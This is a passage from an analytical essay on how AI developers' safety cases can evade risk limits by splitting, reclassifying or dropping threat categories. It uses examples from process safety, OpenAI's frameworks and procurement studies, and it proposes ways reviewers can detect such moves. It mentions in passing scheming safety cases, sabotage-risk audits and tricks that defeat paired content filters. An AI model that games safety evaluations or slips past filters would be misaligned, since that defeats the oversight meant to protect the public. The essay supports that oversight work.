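In layers of protection analysis (LOPA), an analyst can make a similar move with a single multiplication. Bridges and colleagues describe analysts who see that a scenario's frequency is too high and "cook" the numbers by including factors for favorable circumstances, such as the chance that a leak ignites, that someone is nearby, and that the person dies.

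Suppose a company limits chemical releases of a certain size to 0.001 a year, and an analyst calculates a frequency of 0.01 a year. She multiplies by 0.1 for ignition, 0.5 for someone being present and 0.5 for death, values that Bridges and colleagues accept in some situations. The result is 0.00025, which passes. But this is the frequency of a death, and she has compared it with a limit on releases. The company had already allowed for the chances of ignition, presence and death when it set that limit.

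An AI developer could make the same mistake with a limit on successful break-ins at power companies. If it multiplied its estimate of break-ins by the chance that a break-in kills thousands of people, it would be comparing an estimate of catastrophes with a limit on break-ins.

A factor can also be wrong even when the method allows it. Someone may be near a leak because he caused it or because an alarm sent him there. Bridges and colleagues report that in at least one accident, two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers were present because they were investigating a problem at the shift change. Their example of a legitimate factor is the fraction of the year with freezing weather, applied to a heated water pipe in Houston that loses power once a year. The pipe freezes only if the power fails in freezing weather, which lasts about one week in 52, so the expected frequency is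 about 0.02 a year. But they warn that freezing weather causes some power failures, in which case the two events are not independent and the figure is too low.

Analysts can unintentionally put an accident in too low a severity band. Before the Buncefield explosion, according to Bridges and colleagues, most analysts would have expected spilled gasoline to burn in a pool inside the wall around the tank. They would have rated that accident serious but not catastrophic, and would have thought it excessive to require the safeguards that the industry now considers necessary. The opposite error is also common. Some analysts assume that a vessel will burst as soon as its pressure passes the relief valve's setting. A sound vessel would probably hold until three or four times its rated maximum pressure, so moving that scenario to a lower band corrects the estimate.

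Severity bands matter for AI because their boundaries differ between companies, and sometimes between documents from the same company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack on a power grid that killed 500 people and cost $20 billion would fall under only the second.

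### One safety function counted as two

A developer can split the safeguard instead of the threat. One of the LOPA originators has seen companies do this with emergency shutdown systems. In his example, the system has two sensors, a shared logic unit that processes their signals, and two valves. Either sensor can trigger the shutdown, and either valve can carry it out. The company describes this equipment as two separate safety functions, each with one sensor and one valve, and multiplies their failure probabilities.

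Suppose each sensor and each valve fails 1% of the time when needed, and the logic unit fails 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that 5% of sensor failures have a cause that disables both sensors, such as a technician calibrating both wrongly, and that 5% of valve failures have a cause that disables both valves. Each supposedly separate function then fails about 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.001, or 2.1%, of the time. If the two functions were independent, the probability of both failing would be 0.021 × 0.021, or about 0.00044.

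The table compares that calculation with the correct one.

| How the shutdown fails | Counted as two functions | Counted as one |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors fail | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| Both valves fail | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| One function loses its sensor, the other its valve | 0.0002 | None |
| The logic unit fails | 0.00004 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.00044 | 0.0022 |

The correct total is five times higher. In the sensor row, 0.0005 comes from shared causes and about 0.0001 from two separate failures. The split calculation wrongly counts the loss of one sensor and the valve paired with the other sensor as a system failure, although the shared logic unit would let the working sensor close the working valve. But it also treats the logic unit as two units that would both have to fail, which understates the risk. A reviewer could catch this second error without the full calculation. The system always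 needs the logic unit, which fails with a probability of 0.001, so the system's probability of failure can't be lower than that.

If the plant needed the shutdown once a year and the limit were 0.001 accidents a year, the system would pass only if it were assessed as two functions rather than one.

Bridges and colleagues say that companies also make safeguards look better by leaving human error out of the calculation. Standards for these systems count only the instruments, although a worker may switch the system off for maintenance and forget to switch it back on. If such mistakes left the system off 1% of the time, the failure probability in the example would rise from 0.0022 to about 0.012, and the number of sensors would hardly affect it.

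AI developers often rely on several safeguards against the same misuse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives examples of claims a developer could make about malicious users: the model resists their requests, monitoring stops those who get through, and only trustworthy people have access. Suppose a company has one filter for requests and another for answers, and each misses 2% of dangerous exchanges. If the filters failed independently, together they would miss 0.04%. But if a tenth of each filter's misses came from tricks that defeat both, they would miss about 0.23%, nearly six times as many. Attackers would make this worse, because they look for tricks that work on both filters and share the ones they find.

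### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is the clearest public example of an AI developer taking a risk out of a category with a limit. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model was rated High on persuasion if its content could persuade people as effectively as a "country-wide change agent," and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated no higher than Medium after safeguards, so a model's persuasion rating could block its release.

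In April 2025, OpenAI adopted five criteria for the capabilities it tracks. The risk from a tracked capability must be:

- plausible, with an identifiable path to severe harm;
- measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm;
- severe, by OpenAI's definition;
- new, in that nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools available in 2021;
- "instantaneous or irremediable," meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to put it right.

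OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify and removed it from the framework. It said that many of the problems need solutions at the level of systems or society, and that it would continue to prohibit the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and to investigate influence operations. It cited its definition of severe harm but did not explain whether persuasion met each of the five criteria.

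Persuasion moved to a category with no limit, and OpenAI assigned part of the work of dealing with it to society. Nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to act alone over long periods, and its ability to copy itself and survive without help went to a new list of research categories. OpenAI studies these and describes possible responses, but has set no High or Critical thresholds for them. In 2023 it had also counted tests of deception and social engineering under persuasion, and both now appear in the descriptions of research categories.

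OpenAI made the change openly in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and explained it there as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The published record does not establish any other motive.

### Objections to the change

Experts disagreed about whether OpenAI was right. Goldman and Kahn quote Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, who said the decision ignored context, since persuasion can be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the decision was a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems come closer to posing it.

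An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to the reporters anonymously, found the change reasonable. He pointed out that persuasion is hard to test before release and harder to define than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. His argument has some merit, because the harm from propaganda depends on who spreads it and how many people see it, which a company can observe better after release. But a risk that is hard to measure can still be large. The old limit could also stop a release, which monitoring afterward can't do.

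The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a more specific objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The only technical reason he could find for excluding persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which he traced to Meta. He thought the requirement had some merit, since people can often deal with a harm after it begins, but that persuasion might be an exception because the people it affected would no longer want to undo it. The objection is strong for a model at the old Critical level, which could presumably convince people that it was harmless, but weaker for ordinary propaganda, which opponents can answer.

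Mowshowitz accepted the move for nuclear and radiological weapons because he considered biological weapons by far the largest danger in that group. But he opposed the move for autonomy, arguing that a company that cannot yet measure a risk should still set thresholds and judge them qualitatively.

### What has happened since

OpenAI listed manipulation again in May 2026, as one of the four systemic risks in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's definition of manipulation is broad enough to cover influence operations and election interference.

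However, OpenAI has not set a comparable limit for manipulation. For each of the other three systemic risks, it describes three tiers of capability and estimates the severity and probability of harm. It does neither for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory." OpenAI says it reviews each category's tiers when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it has no tiers to review for manipulation. It still believes that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release.

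The coming rewrite of the Preparedness Framework may change this, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the rewrite in August, does not mention persuasion.

### Changes by other developers

No other leading developer is publicly known to have removed a whole category in the same way. Google DeepMind seems to have added one instead. After OpenAI's change, Mowshowitz wrote that similar frameworks at other companies did not include persuasion, but by September 2025 Google DeepMind's framework had harmful manipulation as one of its domains.

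A draft of the EU Code included a change of this kind. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about the draft, which made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final Code does require developers to assess harmful manipulation.

Developers more often shift risks toward someone else's responsibility. When Anthropic dropped its commitment on absolute risk, it made the whole industry responsible for part of the problem. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

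These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but Mowshowitz noted that two companies could still each claim that the other was the reckless one. He suggested that a trusted third party decide whether one company's precautions go further than the other's.

### How the four remedies cope

A regulator who judges each scenario separately has the least protection against reclassification, because the limit depends entirely on the category. The regulator could require developers to use the strictest limit whenever a threat fits more than one category. An attack by criminals working for a foreign state would then face the stricter limit for criminals. This rule would not help with a category that has no limit, or with a threat that no longer fits any listed category.

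Moving a threat between categories doesn't affect a limit on total risk, as long as the total counts both categories. The infrastructure threat adds 0.4% whether the developer calls it a cyberattack or a loss of control. But if the total covers only the categories the developer chooses to track, the developer can meet the limit by dropping a category. Suppose the developer with a total of 0.95%, including the reserve for unlisted threats, also tracked manipulation and estimated its risk at 0.3% a year. The total would be 1.25%, above the limit of 1%. If the developer then stopped tracking manipulation, the total would return to 0.95% and it would pass, although the danger to the public would be the same.

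The regulator should therefore define the total by the harm it wants to prevent and include every route to that harm, whether or not the developer tracks it. When a developer stops tracking a threat, the last estimate should stay in the total until the developer has evidence for a lower one. The regulator could instead count the threat against the reserve, but in this example the reserve is only 0.2%, which is too small to cover it.

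Moves between severity bands need a different correction. If the total counts only attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, lowering an attack's estimated toll from 1,100 deaths to 900 removes its entire 0.4% annual probability from the total. If the regulator instead limits expected deaths, as the FAA does with casualties from rocket launches, the same change only lowers expected deaths from 4.4 a year to 3.6. The developer would then gain little by arguing over which band the attack belongs in.

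If a rule groups threats by kind of harm, a developer can move a threat to another group by describing its harm differently. The description matters less if the rule groups threats by the safeguards they share, because the same monitoring system has to stop the attack under any name. Under the ONR approach, which judges a whole group by its most challenging member, a developer also gains nothing by putting the milder versions of an attack in a lower band. But a threat that the developer has dropped from its framework is in no group, so the regulator has to apply the rule to the full list of threats before the developer removes any.

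Grouping by safeguards is also the only one of the four remedies that directly addresses the problem of one shutdown system being counted as two. The regulator would count safeguards as one if they share a component or if the same trick can defeat them. A limit on the total would not expose the mistake, because the double counting would make the total too low.

An assessment of the whole undertaking should include manipulation even if the developer's framework does not, because manipulation is a possible effect of releasing the model. This approach is weakest on the question of responsibility, because a developer could argue that propaganda is the work of the people who spread it, much as the Utah railway board did not have to study oil wells that other companies would drill. The regulator would need to say in advance that foreseeable misuse counts as an effect of the release. The regulator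 would also need to limit the total harm, since an assessment only describes it.

All four remedies work better if developers cannot remove a category on their own. The EU Code prevents them from doing so for its four named risks, but it lets each signatory choose its own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI could therefore put manipulation back on a list without specifying how much manipulation would be unacceptable.

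## How reviewers can tell evasive splitting from honest detail

If a safety case lists eight infrastructure threats of 0.05% each, a reviewer cannot tell from the list why the developer divided the danger that way, because a careful analyst and an evasive one could write the same list. She needs the earlier drafts and the working behind the numbers to see how the developer arrived at it. But she should first check whether the division affects the result.

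### Regrouping the estimates

The eight threats add up to 0.4%, so the reviewer regroups them in four ways. If they added up to only 0.08%, she would not need to, because no grouping could exceed the limit of 0.1%. Grouped by shared cause, taken here as the type of attacker, the threats form four entries of 0.1%, which just pass. If she groups them by capability, safeguard or outcome, at least one entry exceeds the limit, as the earlier comparison of grouping rules showed. The developer now has to justify its choice of sectors, although this result is not evidence of bad faith.

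The reviewer can't do this with the eight totals alone. The 0.05% for water includes attacks through the developer's service and attacks with a stolen copy of the model, and it mixes phishing with software flaws. With eight sectors, five methods and two ways of accessing the model, she needs up to 80 underlying figures, or the calculation that produced them. If the analysts never worked at that level of detail, she can ask them for rough shares. Where entries overlap, she also needs to know how often the analysts expect them to occur together.

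### Comparing drafts with the dates of the estimates

Suppose the developer's list in March has one entry for attacks on infrastructure. On April 10 its analysts put the risk at 0.4%, and by April 24 they have split the entry into eight. The timing suggests evasion, but an honest team might do the same, because a high estimate is a good reason to study a threat more closely. If the analysts had split the entry before anyone estimated the risk, evasion would be much less likely, although experienced people might have guessed that the estimate would exceed the limit.

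The reviewer can learn more by comparing threats just above the limit with threats just below it. If the limit is 0.1%, a threat at 0.09% deserves nearly as much study as one at 0.11%. If the analysts divided every threat slightly above the limit and none slightly below it, the importance of the threats does not explain the pattern. She should also check where the analysts stopped dividing. An analyst who wants to understand attacks on the power grid has no reason to stop exactly when every piece passes.

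This comparison requires earlier drafts of the safety case, which many AI developers may not have. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize recent work on AI safety cases for focusing on the deployment decision. In older industries, they explain, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. A developer that worked this way would have dated drafts to show a reviewer, while one that assembled its case in the last weeks before a release might have only the final list.

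British nuclear operators must also review their safety cases periodically as a condition of their licenses. ONR says this is necessary because plants degrade, operators modify them, and people use them in ways the designers did not foresee. These reviews give inspectors an earlier version to compare with the current one. For AI, comparing published versions would not be enough, because a developer can rearrange its threats several times before it submits anything.

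### Tracing what moved or disappeared

The reviewer should then account for every entry in the old list. Suppose the developer revises its eight sector threats between March and June.

| March entry | Risk in March | What happened by June | Risk in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, water, gas, telecommunications, transport | 0.25% | No change | 0.25% |
| Hospitals | 0.05% | Hospitals replaced vulnerable equipment | 0.025% |
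| Payments | 0.05% | The developer moved it to "financial harm," which has no limit | 0.05%, outside the list |
| Food distribution | 0.05% | The entry disappeared | Unknown |

The infrastructure total falls from 0.4% to 0.275%. Better equipment accounts for 0.025 percentage points of that drop, and the other 0.1 come from one threat that changed category and another that no longer appears. Until the developer explains those two changes, the reviewer should use a total of 0.375%.

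An analyst might have merged food distribution into transport and forgotten to raise the transport estimate. This innocent mistake would have the same effect on the total as a deliberate omission.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects nuclear safety cases to include a fault schedule, a table that links each fault to the sequences of events that could follow and to the safety measures that deal with them. An AI developer could keep a similar table of threats and safeguards, with an extra column showing where each entry appeared in the previous version. A reviewer could then trace the entries from one version to the next in an afternoon.

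### Checking that the pieces make up the whole

An analyst can account for every entry and still leave out part of the original threat. To check for this, the reviewer estimates the undivided threat by a different method. The earlier estimate by stages, from attempt to access to catastrophe, came to 0.4%. If the developer's eight sector estimates added up to only 0.28%, the reviewer would ask about the missing 0.12 percentage points.

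Some of it might be coordinated attacks that do moderate damage in several sectors at once. Some might be attacks on dams or chemical plants, which are in none of the eight sectors. Or the estimate by stages might be too high, since nobody knows these probabilities precisely. The developer can address the first two possibilities by adding an entry for all other attacks on infrastructure, and the third by showing which stages it disputes.

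### Comparing with an independent list

The reviewer should write her own list of threats before she reads the developer's, as the NRC asks reactor applicants to start from a blank sheet. The two lists will differ in length, but this alone means little because some people write longer lists than others.

An uneven difference is more informative. Suppose the reviewer has two entries for infrastructure, three for biological weapons and three for misalignment, while the developer has eight, three and four. If infrastructure is also the only danger that would exceed its risk limit with fewer entries, she can ask why the developer covered it in so much more detail than the others. The answer may be that the company employs several former power and water engineers, who wrote about what they knew.

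### What each division adds

Whenever a split changes the verdict, the reviewer asks what the analysts gained from it. Separate entries for electricity and water make sense if different experts assessed them, the evidence came from different tests, or the two industries have different defenses. An analyst who made the split for one of these reasons can usually show the supporting work.

In the infrastructure example, the eight equal figures should make the reviewer suspicious. Hospitals, power grids and payment systems differ so much that separate studies would be unlikely to give 0.05% for each. Someone probably estimated the total and divided it by eight. The division would then add no information, and its only effect would be to get the threat past the limit.

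Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what the developer already wants to do. They also object to a proposal to give pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, its own safety case, because decisions at one stage of development affect the others. A reviewer can accept such a division if the developer explains how it dealt with those effects.

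A developer should keep any division that improves the analysis, since the reviewer can still add the pieces together.

### Czech contracts just below a threshold

Economists have studied a related problem with much more data. They look for bunching, an unusual number of cases just on the favorable side of a threshold. The best-known relevant example comes from the Czech Republic, where a reform in July 2006 let public bodies avoid open auctions for smaller contracts. If officials expected a construction contract to cost less than 20 million koruna (about $1 million), they could invite as few as five firms of their choosing to bid. The officials estimated the cost themselves, much as AI developers estimate their own risks.

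*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found that contracts bunched just below the new thresholds, most clearly in construction and services. An earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (Palguta and Pertold, 2015), describes the method in detail. The data cover more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion.

The two economists first drew a smooth curve through the number of contracts at each value, leaving out the last 750,000 koruna below the threshold. They then compared the curve with the actual number of contracts in that range. There were 581 more construction contracts than the curve predicted, 501 more for services and 282 more for goods. Together these 1,364 extra contracts made up 11% of all those awarded under the simplified procedure.

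However, some contracts might have clustered near 20 million koruna anyway, because people like round numbers. To allow for this, Palguta and Pertold compared the same range of values before and after the reform. The number of contracts within 250,000 koruna below the threshold rose by 156% for construction, 182% for services and 113% for goods. These estimates of bunching are smaller than those from the smooth curve, but the increase was still far too large to be chance.

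The cluster stayed at the legal threshold from 2007 to 2010, whereas it should have moved up with building costs if the government had begun to need more projects of about that size. The mix of spending also hardly changed, with construction at about 66% of the total value both before and after the reform.

All this is good evidence that officials adjusted their estimates to get below the threshold, but it does not show why. The 2015 draft lists three possible motives. Officials might have wanted to save their organization the time and cost of an auction, which could benefit the public. They might have wanted to save themselves the effort. Or they might have wanted to give the contract to an ally.

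To test for favoritism, Palguta and Pertold looked at which firms won the contracts. Czech law at the time let companies issue shares without recording who owned them, and such firms had appeared in many corruption scandals. After the reform, the chance that one of these firms won a contract just below the threshold roughly tripled. They also charged more than firms with known owners did for contracts with the same expected value. An official who only wanted to avoid paperwork would have no reason to prefer them.

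But anonymous firms won only 2.6% of all the contracts, so even if their share tripled near the threshold, ordinary companies would still have won most of the contracts there. The study shows that favoritism was probably one motive, but not which contracts it affected or how many. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) applied bunching methods to later changes to the Czech thresholds, in 2012 and 2016, and again found a concentration of contracts.

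The Czech officials seem mostly to have lowered their estimates, but the data record each project as a whole, so it is hard to tell from them whether someone had split a larger one. A reviewer of AI threat models who found bunching would have the same problem, since low estimates and split threats can both produce it.

### Indian mines and American factories

Indian mining provides a closer parallel to splitting. In September 2006, India made its environmental clearance process stricter for many mines, but mines below 5 hectares did not need clearance until a Supreme Court ruling in 2012. *Harnessing transparency initiatives to improve India's environmental clearance process* (Pande and Sudarshan, 2019) reports that between 2006 and 2007, the number of new mining leases for 5 to 15 hectares fell by 73, while the number for 5 hectares or less rose by 242. This is what one would expect if companies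 had divided mines of around 15 hectares into three.

Leases for mines larger than 15 hectares stayed broadly steady, so a general mining boom is an unlikely explanation. But the figures don't identify any particular mine that was divided, and some of the 242 additional leases could have gone to new companies that chose small sites. Pande and Sudarshan call their evidence on the overall reform descriptive. A more direct test of splitting would be to look for neighboring small leases with the same owner.

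The same reform also removed an incentive at another threshold. Previously, only mines above 25 hectares had to hold a public hearing, and there was slight bunching just below that size. After smaller mines had to hold hearings too, the bunching seemed to shrink, but the difference was only about two mines, so this is weak confirmation.

Splitting a mine can also make the damage worse. Balietti, Page and colleagues (2018), in *Lease Splitting and Dirty Entrants*, found significant bunching of lease sizes below 5 hectares between 2000 and 2013. Districts with a higher proportion of small mines lost more forest per hectare leased. Dividing a threat on paper can do harm only indirectly, if the developer then installs weaker safeguards.

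Among American factories, by contrast, bunching may reflect a real improvement. Under the Clean Air Act, a factory usually counts as a major source of pollution if it has the potential to emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year. Consultants calculate this potential from the factory's design, its pollution controls and the hours its permit allows it to run. Major sources face tighter standards and more enforcement.

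Preliminary results in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) show substantial bunching just below regulatory thresholds among 46,348 facilities. To test whether consultants had manipulated the figures, the paper compares each factory's stated potential emissions with its actual emissions. Factories near the threshold emitted roughly a fifth of their stated potential. If most of those just below it had understated their potential by 30%, they would have emitted nearly 29% of the stated figure. The paper concludes that many large firms shrink to avoid regulation, so the air near those factories is presumably cleaner than it would otherwise be.

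AI reviewers cannot repeat this test directly, because they cannot compare a 0.05% chance of catastrophe with the number of catastrophes last year. But they can check some of the figures behind that estimate. If a developer assumes its filter misses 2% of dangerous requests, outside testers can measure how many it misses.

### What bunching can prove in a short list

A safety case might contain a dozen threats, far fewer than the thousands of contracts or factories in these studies. A cluster just below the limit can still be striking. Suppose that honest estimates would be independent of one another and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.001% and 0.1%. An estimate would then be as likely to fall between 0.001% and 0.01% as between 0.01% and 0.1%. The chance that any one estimate is within 30% of the limit, meaning between 0.07% and 0.1%, is

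log₁₀(0.1/0.07) ÷ 2 = 0.0775.

Out of twelve threats, about one should be in that range. The chance of finding five or more there is the sum, for j from 5 to 12, of

C(12, j) × 0.0775^j × 0.9225^(12 − j),

where C(12, j) is the number of ways to choose j threats from twelve. The answer is about 0.0014, or 1 in 700.

That small chance depends heavily on the assumptions, so it may be less damning than it seems. If honest estimates covered only one order of magnitude, from 0.01% to 0.1%, the chance would be about 2.7%, roughly twenty times higher. Estimates from a single team are also unlikely to be independent. A reviewer should choose the range before she sees the list, because trying several, such as 10%, 20% and 30% below the limit, makes her more likely to find a cluster by chance.

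Such a cluster could also easily arise innocently, because developers have good reason to add safeguards to a threat until it passes and then stop. Suppose that all twelve threats began well above the limit and that each new safeguard halves the risk. If the developer stops as soon as each threat passes, all twelve risks will end up between 0.05% and 0.1%. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within that range, about half will be within 30% of the limit, and the chance of finding five or more there rises from 1 in 700 to about five in six.

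The reviewer therefore has to look for other evidence that fits one explanation better than the rest.

| Possible reason for the cluster | What the reviewer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The developer stopped adding safeguards once each threat passed | Estimates that fell when new safeguards arrived, and tests of those safeguards |
| Analysts lowered their estimates to pass | Lower figures with no new safeguard or evidence |
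| Someone divided larger threats | Fewer and larger entries in earlier drafts |
| Analysts rounded their figures | Repeated round numbers, including some far from the limit |

A developer can also split a threat without causing any bunching. In the infrastructure example, all eight threats are at half the limit, so none is within 30% of it, and a reviewer who relied on this test would miss an obvious case of splitting. Bunching is better used to choose which safety cases to examine first. A regulator that collected hundreds of threat lists from many developers could also compare lists from before and after it introduced a limit, as Palguta and Pertold did with contracts.

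### Whether the reviewer has to prove intent

The reviewer usually does not need to know what the developer intended to judge whether a model should be released. Once she has regrouped the infrastructure threats, their total risk is 0.4% whether the analyst was devious, careless or thorough. Similarly, when the European Court of Justice ruled on Ireland's environmental thresholds, it did not require proof that anyone had abused them.

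This is fortunate, because intent is very hard to prove. The Czech study needed a change in the law, six years of data and a register of company owners to make favoritism plausible, and it still could not show that any particular official was guilty. A reviewer with one safety case has much less evidence. An accusation based on a suspicious pattern could also lead honest analysts to write shorter lists, which would make the next safety case worse.

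Pouikli and Tsakalogianni (2022), in *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic*, suggest a way to act on suspicious patterns without proving intent. They study European and Greek environmental cases, looking for criteria that could serve as rebuttable presumptions: an authority would treat a project that met the criteria as split unless the developer showed otherwise. Similarly, an AI regulator could presume that two entries are one threat if they rely on the same safeguards and the developer separated them after the combined estimate exceeded the risk limit. The developer could rebut this with, for example, an earlier plan to study the two separately.

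A regulator would need evidence of intent to justify a heavy penalty. Intent also affects how far the reviewer can trust the rest of the safety case. Regrouping the entries corrects the sum but not any false estimates in it, and a company that deliberately split one threat may also have lowered its estimates for others. If the drafts contain a message asking an analyst to divide an entry until it passes, the reviewer should recheck the underlying numbers across the whole case.

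The case for ignoring motives is also weaker if the reviewer lacks the authority to combine entries. If she must judge each entry as the developer wrote it, she can challenge the result only by arguing that the developer acted improperly. Letting her combine entries makes the discussion less hostile, because the developer can accept a correction without admitting wrongdoing.

### What AI reviewers are given

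To follow this procedure, a reviewer needs the dated drafts of the threat list and the estimates behind each entry. She also needs the authority to regroup threats and enough independence to report a result the developer dislikes. Few outside assessors of AI systems have had all of these.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that in December 2025 most outside evaluators could send a model questions and read its answers but could not see how it worked. A few got early or privileged access. The documents that companies published with their models often left out how outsiders had tested them, and companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess the risk. An evaluator who can only question the model can discover that it writes dangerous code, but not that the developer's list of threat models had one cyberattack entry in March and eight in April.

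The situation had improved somewhat by autumn 2026, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) reports that most outside evaluations had still not included access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether the developers' safeguards and practices are sufficient. OpenAI's embedded assessors may get much closer to the evidence, but access to safeguards and monitoring systems does not necessarily include old drafts of a risk assessment.

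A few reviewers have examined a developer's arguments as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits of this kind. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers assessed Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). They found important gaps between the argument and the rigor that such a critical decision demands, which they attributed more to the state of the field than to the company. They also worried that publishing criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases.

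A reviewer who sees only the safety case for a single threat can usefully check its risk estimate, but she can't tell whether the threat was split from a larger one. She needs the full list of threats, even if she is qualified to assess only a few of them.

Laws and codes have begun to require outside evaluations and audits, but not this kind of review. The EU Code calls for independent external evaluators of models. The Illinois bill SB 315, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes it, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. An auditor could confirm that a company had assessed every threat on its list without checking how the company drew up the list. A regulator could prevent this by telling auditors to regroup the threats and report any change in the result.

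Developers' own commitments are often weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework a score of 10% for having third parties vet its evaluation methods. The framework did not mention such vetting, although it allowed the company to involve outside experts "as needed" when analyzing a risk. Because the company decides when it needs those experts, it could wait to consult them until it has settled on its list of threat models.

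Ziosi and colleagues find little consensus on how outside assessments should work, what they should cover or what should happen to the results. They see how much access to give assessors as a central difficulty, because sensitive material could leak or help someone misuse a model. This concern is serious for model weights and detailed descriptions of attacks, but less so for the material a reviewer needs to detect splitting. A developer could show her the name, date, estimate and safeguards for each entry in every draft, and withhold the technical details of attacks. If a particular estimate looked wrong, she could read the rest on the company's premises.

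The reviewer's independence is harder to arrange. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluations are expensive, technically complex and often depend on access that only the developer can grant. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may hesitate to combine eight passing threats into one that fails. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the reviewer, charging the developer a fixed fee, and requiring the developer to hand over the drafts. The reviewer should also be able to publish the regrouped totals without the developer's consent, since a number such as 0.4% does not help an attacker.
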